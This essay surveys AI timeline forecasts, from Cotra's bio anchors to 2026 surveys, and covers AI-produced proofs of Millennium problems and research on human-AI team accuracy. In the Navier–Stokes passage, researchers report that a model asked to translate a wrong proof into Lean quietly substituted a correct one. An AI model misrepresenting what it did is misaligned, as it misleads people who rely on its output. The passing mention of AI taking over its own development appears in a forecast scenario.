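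Cotra averaged the anchors, and her forecast for human-level AI centred on the 2050s. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argued that this now looks about 20 years too late, although most of her premises held up. It drew on a review by John Crox, which found that she came close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the rate was nearer 200 percent. Her evidence came mainly from one study of image classifiers, and researchers later found much faster gains on harder tasks. She had said that she spent less time on the algorithms part of her forecast than on any other.

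Alexander describes the gap to be closed as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective training computation (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows 3.6-fold a year, as the forecast assumed, closing that gap takes about 22 years. At the 10.7-fold rate in Crox's data, it takes less than 12. If the brain needed 100 times as much computation as Cotra assumed, the faster growth would make up the difference in just under two years. The forecast therefore depended less on the long-debated questions about neurons and firing rates than on the growth rate, which Cotra had barely researched.

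Critics had predicted some of this. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model rested on a few rough guesses, such as the algorithm figure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that treating such guesses as fixed numbers made the forecast overconfident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, rejected the whole method because he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thought that no such approach had appeared by 2026, but that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner.

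To judge how far AI algorithms fell short of the brain, Cotra compared kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays David Schneider-Joseph's more recent objection that most of these biological comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure the state of AI in 2020.

By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her forecasts from that January about AI and software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

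Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had defended a more modest use of her method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted many of the specific criticisms but thought the anchors could still set limits on AI timelines. The comparison with the brain is most useful for setting such limits. Anyone who now says computers are too small to match human thought has to side with the most pessimistic minority of 1992 or appeal to something other than operations per second, such as memory or energy.

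Even as a limit, the brain's total capacity is a poor guide to how much computing a particular job needs. Moravec estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, so a pocket calculator is faster at arithmetic than a brain rated at 100 million MIPS. Bara's rough figures suggest that language models do reasoning tasks with 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second, while a robot that sees and handles objects in real time may need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. If those figures are even approximately right, much of the brain's capacity is used for seeing and moving, and a computer could do a tax lawyer's work with far less capacity than a whole brain has.

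## When machines were predicted to pass people, and how the predictions have fared

Cheap computers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed about when he expected. Predictions of what computers would be able to do have been less accurate. The best-known early ones were decades too soon, but in the past two years most forecasters have underestimated what AI systems would do.

### The best-known predictions

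| Who, and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | In about 50 years, an average interrogator will have at most a "70 per cent" chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questions | Missed in 2000, met by 2025 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | Within ten years, a computer will be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, 29 years late |
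| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Within ten years, a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Missed in 1968; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which dated from the 1930s |
| Simon, 1965 | Within 20 years, machines will be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | Missed in 1985, and still untrue |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | More probably than not, people will build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | Did not happen |
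| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | By 1973 to 1978, a machine will be as intelligent all round as an ordinary person | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised" if greater-than-human intelligence arrives before 2005 or after 2030 | It did not arrive before 2005; the later date is still open |
| Hans Moravec, 1998 | Cheap machines will match the brain's processing power in the 2020s | Met, by his own estimate of the brain |
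| Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer will pass a long and strict Turing test by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The "Singularity" will come in 2045, when that year's new machine intelligence will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005 | Open |

Minsky's prediction comes from an interview in *Life* magazine, and he later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

Turing's prediction is easier to judge than most because his test had a clear pass mark. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had interrogators chat with a person and a language model at the same time. When the model was GPT-4.5 playing a character, the interrogators correctly identified the person only 27 percent of the time. Without the character, they were right about 64 percent of the time, which is still within Turing's limit. Turing also predicted that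 the machine would need about 10⁹ bits of memory, or 125 megabytes, and ordinary home computers had roughly that much in 2000. As with Moravec's prediction, the hardware arrived on time, but the program took another 25 years and ran on far larger machines than Turing had in mind.

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is the subject of a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which sets a much harder test. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Turing thought a harder test would take much longer to pass. In a BBC discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance. Turing could therefore be called 25 years too optimistic about the easier test and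 possibly too cautious about the harder one.

Programs eventually fulfilled Simon and Newell's predictions about chess and theorems, but almost three decades late. Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do all human work has not come true, and no machine has come close. He and Newell had good reason to think that a program could learn to search for a checkmate or a proof, since they had written some of the first programs that did this. To extend the claim to every kind of work, Simon had to assume that the remaining problems would be similar.

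Good's forecast is hard to judge because "more probable than not" may mean 55 percent, and someone who gives an event those odds should expect to be wrong nearly half the time. Vinge was more careful. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such machines within thirty years, so Vinge named calendar years to ensure that repeating his forecast later would not extend its deadline.

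Famous predictions also give a misleading picture of what most specialists thought, because bold predictions are more memorable than cautious ones. In a 1972 survey that few people now quote, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when a machine would reach adult human intelligence. Almost all thought it would take at least 20 years, and they divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and longer.

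### A study of 95 forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to look beyond the famous predictions. They used 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, that the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala converted each prediction into a single year, roughly the one by which its author thought such a machine more likely than not. They then compared experts' predictions with other people's, and old predictions with recent ones.

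More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after their prediction. Experts disagreed widely with one another, and their forecasts as a group were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Recent forecasts also resembled those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives, when it might still save them, but found no support for it.

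They had expected experts to do badly because people predicting human-level AI don't get the practice that builds good judgment. Weather forecasters get it by facing similar problems over and over and soon learning whether they were right.

The study's collection of forecasts isn't a fair sample of opinion, because a researcher who expected no progress for 200 years had little reason to publish a date. The study is good evidence that nobody should trust a forecast merely because an expert made it, but weaker evidence that AI is far away. If human-level AI does arrive, some people will have predicted it correctly 20 years in advance, with forecasts that looked no different at the time from the ones that failed.

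### What researchers say when someone asks them

A survey avoids part of this problem by asking everyone on a list, including those who would never have volunteered a date. In a 2012 and 2013 survey described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by around 2040 to 2050.

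AI Impacts runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. It carried out the fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies. The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year in which respondents thought this would become as likely as not has moved sharply:

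| Survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

In 2016 researchers expected machines to pass people in 45 years, and in 2024 they expected it in 18. Only about a tenth of those invited to the 2024 survey replied. The organisers also think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its invitees. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts released them, so they don't reflect anything researchers learned in 2025 or 2026.

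Survey respondents also forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation. The date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This makes little sense on its face, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the gap arises because the question about jobs requires economic deployment as well as ability. But respondents in the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), were told to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt. The organisers say they don't know why the gap is so large.

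One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before people are asked about all occupations, they consider particular ones, such as surgeon, and name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon's work may find it harder to believe that a machine will do all of it than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

The form of the question also affects the dates people give. The organisers ask some people for the years in which an event will reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and ask others how likely it is within a certain number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates. Either way, each person supplies only three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst then has to fit a full curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and that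 both steps require judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 percent. The average is 40 percent but the middle answer is 20, so an analyst who averages will report an earlier date than one who takes the middle answer.

### Panels, platforms and one forecasting group

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly questions the same panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting things such as elections and wars. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert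 gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The assumption makes the dates sound earlier than they are. If the chance of AGI this century is only 80 percent, the overall chance reaches 50 percent only once AGI has arrived in 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8) of the cases in which it arrives this century, so the expert date for even odds must be later than 2050. A question from an earlier round also caused confusion. The Institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" course, and its report initially presented the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. The Institute restored the original wording after readers objected in November 2025.

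Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, settles its questions with specific tests. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a Turing test, do well on a university entrance exam in mathematics and a test of common-sense language, and learn an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" has to pass a longer Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car from the instructions. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. Both dates are years earlier than the survey dates, but a system could pass either set of tests without being able to do a lawyer's or a nurse's whole job.

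The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) asked when an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Their preferred method tracks how much AI increases engineers' speed. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, the gain is 0.5. Doubling the gain once makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again makes them three times as fast. The group extends this trend until the gain is large enough for the company to do without the engineers.

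Three months later the group brought its dates forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied on METR's estimates of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. By these estimates, progress had risen to 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), which makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The group calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

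This is a large change to base on one uncertain measurement of one company. METR said it would not be surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which by the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of 1.24 to 2.6 times. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were unlikely to change its main conclusions.

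| Forecaster | When asked | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Automated researchers beat the best human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
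| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

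Part of the 71-year gap between the first and last dates reflects disagreement about the pace of progress. The rest comes from differing definitions, since machines could replace a company's AI researchers long before they could replace a surgeon.

Some researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3 percent said AGI existed, and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. But only 5.9 percent thought that a system far beyond the best human experts in many fields existed, and 52.4 percent said AGI would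 need a fundamental breakthrough. The figures are rough because the sample is small, but they show that the predicted date can move up to the present when AGI is defined as matching a well-trained person across many tasks rather than surpassing people at every one.

### Forecasts from the past two years

It is too early to check forecasts for 2042, but many of the same people also made predictions for 2025 and 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compared a number of these predictions with what happened. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, so he was also checking his own predictions.

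| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32 percent solved (Todd, higher than most) | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 23 percent solved (Todd, well above average) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
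| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the Institute asked its forecasters what it would be by the end of the year. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Todd, the model had already reached the three hours that most people expected for December.

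This measure depends heavily on the success rate required. At 50 percent, METR estimated the same model's horizon at 16 hours or more. It also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, so forecasts of the 50 percent horizon may become impossible to check.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the new rate and the old one, but the faster rate continued. He also took low scores to mean little progress. On many tests, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. A forecaster who expects a two-point gain to be followed by another two points will therefore guess far too low.

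Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that when they promised something in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

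There are reasons to be careful with this scorecard. It covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, and Todd has long argued that AGI could come soon. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of its problems, so the old forecasts and the latest scores may not refer to exactly the same test. Developers also work hardest on abilities that are easy to score, so a forecaster who underestimated progress on programming problems could still be right about how long it will take to automate a planning department.

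Not every forecast underestimated the pace of change. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The most striking miss was in pure mathematics. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 asked when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, chose these in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054, 12 years later than the same survey's date for machines that do every task better than people, although solving such problems is presumably one of those tasks. The survey asks only some of its respondents about each milestone,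 so the inconsistency may partly reflect different people answering the two questions.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed in the equations can become infinite in a finite time, a "blowup" after which the equations would no longer describe the fluid. OpenAI's system proved that a fluid at rest can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and that checking it by computer took another 17.

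Clay's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem offers four routes to the prize, two of which allow an outside force. But most people who speak of the problem mean the version without one, which OpenAI's proof left open, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI on related equations, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, which OpenAI denies.

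OpenAI released the proof as a written paper and as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. The Lean version passed this check, which is strong evidence for the exact statement in the code. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem and that the code contains no extra assumptions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reported finding no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had done so.

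A successful check of the code does not show that the written paper is right, because the two do not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that one intermediate estimate is stronger in the paper than in the code's proof, and that elsewhere the code reaches a different estimate by a different argument.

They illustrate the difficulty with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code passed. The Lean proof was sound, but the proof they had asked the model to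 translate was still wrong.

Bastounis and his colleagues do not claim to know whether OpenAI's paper is correct. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Anders Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. Clay said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. As of late November 2026, a computer has checked a proof of the version with an outside force, but mathematicians have not finished checking it and Clay has not accepted it.

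In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half of another Millennium problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the code matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

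On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof a day later. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published in the same newspaper on 25 November, says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the statement. The earlier article is probably more reliable here because it quotes the certificate directly. Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, but they have not released the numerical data that others need to check a key step.

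If even one of these results holds, the survey's median was about 28 years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did better on an easier question. They gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. A single event cannot show that 10 percent was wrong, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027, although he expected faster progress than most of the panel. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

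### Forecasts that ran too fast

A different choice of forecasts gives almost the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It marked these four as wrong:

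- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years.
- Elon Musk predicted an AI cleverer than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and noticeably change what companies produce.

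The website has no named author, and five results are too few to give a meaningful success rate. Some of its marks are debatable. Altman had said only that this "may" happen, and agents that write software went on sale that year, so the dispute is about how much they changed. Amodei's prediction was wrong for the software industry as a whole, but in May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code it added to its own products and systems. This roughly fits Todd's rule about company leaders, if the leader is talking about his own company. Hinton later admitted that he was wrong about the timing.

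Todd and the Ledger reach different conclusions mainly because they assessed different people's predictions. Todd scored the typical answers of large groups, which included many cautious forecasters. The Ledger picked statements that had attracted attention, much as historians have done with Simon and Minsky, and bold predictions attract more attention than careful ones.

The subject of the forecast also matters. Most of the recent forecasts that expected progress to be too slow were about tests, whereas Hinton, Amodei and Altman made predictions about hospitals and offices. Revenue is an exception, because customers spent more on AI than superforecasters expected. But a hospital can pay for an AI system and still employ its radiologists, so test scores and spending don't establish when the system would replace them.

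## Whether a person adds anything to a machine that is more accurate

A hospital that buys an accurate program and keeps its radiologists may hope that the two together will make fewer mistakes than the program alone. In the earlier example they made more, because the radiologist corrected 7 of the program's wrong answers but replaced 13 right ones. A simple calculation shows how good a person has to be at spotting errors to improve on a machine.

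### The condition for beating the machine

Compare the team's answers with the machine's, case by case. A case on which both are right, or both wrong, makes no difference to the gap between their scores. The whole gap comes from the remaining cases:

team's accuracy − machine's accuracy = (share of cases where the machine is wrong and the team right) − (share of cases where the machine is right and the team wrong).

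The team therefore beats the machine only if it rescues more answers than it spoils.

Suppose a machine reads 1,000 scans with 95 percent accuracy, getting 950 right and 50 wrong. If a radiologist corrects 10 of the errors, she improves the overall accuracy only if she wrongly changes fewer than 10 of the 950 right answers, or about 1 percent. A machine with 99 percent accuracy would make only 10 errors. If she still corrected a fifth of them, she would fix 2, so she would have to wrongly change fewer than 2 of the 990 right answers. She would have to be about five times as careful about raising false alarms, even though she was as good at finding errors as before.

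If a machine's accuracy is *a*, and a person corrects a share *c* of its errors but changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones, the two together are more accurate than the machine alone when *c* × (1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*. At 95 percent accuracy, *s* must be less than 1/19 of *c*. At 99 percent, it must be less than 1/99 of *c*.

The radiologist can improve on the machine's score even if she is less accurate overall, as long as she is right more often than the machine on the scans where she overrules it. The scans where she should overrule it are hard to pick out. Suppose each scan has a yes-or-no answer, she gets 80 percent right by herself, the machine gets 95 percent right, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 230 scans in 1,000, and the machine will be right on 190 of these. To improve the score, she has to overrule it on more of the other 40 than of the 190.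 If the machine is 99 percent accurate, they will disagree on 206 scans, and she will be right on 8 of them.

A person is more likely to improve the results if the machine marks the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose the better machine marks 20 scans as uncertain and 8 of its 10 errors are among them, so it gets only 12 of the 20 right. A radiologist who reads only those 20 scans and gets 16 right raises the total number of correct readings from 990 to 994, although she is much less accurate than the machine in general.

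It also helps if the person has information the machine lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in 1954. A formula might predict very reliably that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Psychologists still call such exceptions "broken-leg" cases. The danger is that people often see exceptions where there are none.

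### Eight patterns of reliance

To find out why some teams succeed, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, recorded whether three things were right or wrong: the person's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which they call reliance patterns. In four of the eight, the person and the AI disagree:

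| Person at first | AI | Final decision | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly overruled the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrongly overruled the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Rightly took its advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrongly took its advice |

If a team always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on, it is more accurate than the AI alone when the person overrules the AI rightly more often than wrongly. It is more accurate than the person alone when the person switches to the AI's answer rightly more often than wrongly. Synergy requires the team to beat both, but if the AI is more accurate than the person, any team that beats the AI also beats the person, so only the overrulings need checking.

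People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share, so Campagner and colleagues proved a more general condition for a person using an AI to be more accurate than either alone. The number of times the person rightly overrules the AI, minus the number of times they wrongly do so, must exceed the net number of correct answers lost by changing shared answers. The number of times they take good advice, minus the number of times they take bad advice, must also exceed that loss.

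They applied this to data from seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided:

| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | AI rightly overruled | AI wrongly overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 times | 238 times |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
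| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Three of the seven teams, those for spinal fractures, colitis and bowel growths, achieved synergy. In all three, the doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the doctors overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They think a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, so the team doesn't benefit from what those people know.

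The counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the doctors seldom changed their minds. In the four unsuccessful studies combined, doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 86 percent of the time, but doctors who were wrong when the AI was right took its advice only 34 percent of the time. Because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, their stubbornness did more harm than good. The doctors in the colitis study were just as stubborn, but it helped them because they were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

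None of the seven studies was designed to test this theory, and five used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real one. The two that used real systems, for spinal fractures and bowel growths, were both successes. The doctors in those two studies followed correct advice 77 percent of the time, but two studies are too few to establish that using real systems caused these results.

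### When the person and the machine share their evidence

Two opinions are worth much more than one if they rest on different evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of having it. If both examine the patient independently and flag it, the chance is 83 percent.

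The doctor and the AI may instead have noticed the same shadow on the same X-ray, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation counts the shadow twice and becomes too confident, a mistake called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of a person who makes this mistake.

In the model, the person and the AI each gather clues from a common pool. The "overlap" is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The strength of a source is the amount of information it carries, or technically its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. If the doctor's clues and the background knowledge that everyone starts with each have a strength of 1, then an AI of strength *s*, with an overlap of λ, leaves the assisted doctor with an average squared error of

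1 / (2 + *s*) + 2λ*s* / (2 + *s*)².

The first term is the error she would make if the AI's evidence really were independent of hers, and the second is the penalty for the overlap. With an overlap of 67 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Strength of the AI | Error of doctor alone | Error of AI alone | Error of doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
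| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse, because it mostly repeats what she knows. The AI of strength 0.9 produces synergy. The strongest AI makes the doctor better than before, but she should leave the decision to it. Synergy occurs only when the AI's strength is between two thresholds, about 0.68 and 1.10 in this example.

There are two thresholds only when the overlap is moderate. If the doctor is familiar with less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps her, and only the upper threshold remains. That threshold rises to about 1.55 at an overlap of 45 percent. If the overlap is above 75 percent in this example, there is no synergy at any strength, and the hospital should use whichever of the two is more accurate.

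Amin and colleagues infer that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This assumes the AI can get enough clues to pass the upper threshold, which may not be true where the important ones are seen at the bedside and nobody writes them down. The upper threshold exists only because the doctor misuses the advice. If she weighed it perfectly, she would improve on any AI that lacked even one of her clues. The model therefore gives hospitals a reason to show doctors which part of the AI's advice is new to them, and developers a reason to train AI on what doctors tend to miss.

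### What the experiments found

The best evidence on how teams of people and AI perform in practice comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone divided each difference in average scores by the usual spread of scores. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

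On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better. When the person was the better partner, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it.

One set of experiments used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why the person contributes least where the machine is furthest ahead.

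Comparing a team with the better of its partners also makes the standard slightly too high. If a person and an AI are about equally good, chance partly decides which one scores higher, and the team then has to beat the luckier one. This might explain some of the shortfall when the partners are close in ability, but a gap of 0.54 is too large to explain this way.

Researchers hoped that people would use AI more wisely if it explained its answers or stated how confident it was. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither significantly affected synergy. Dividing the work between people and AI looked more promising, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance.

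Those experiments mostly used systems older than today's language models. Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same pattern in their 2026 analysis of generative AI, which draws on almost entirely different studies. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better partner, or 0.20 short with unusual results excluded. Synergy was greater when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but that finding is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ from others in other ways too. AI agents searched for and read the studies, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

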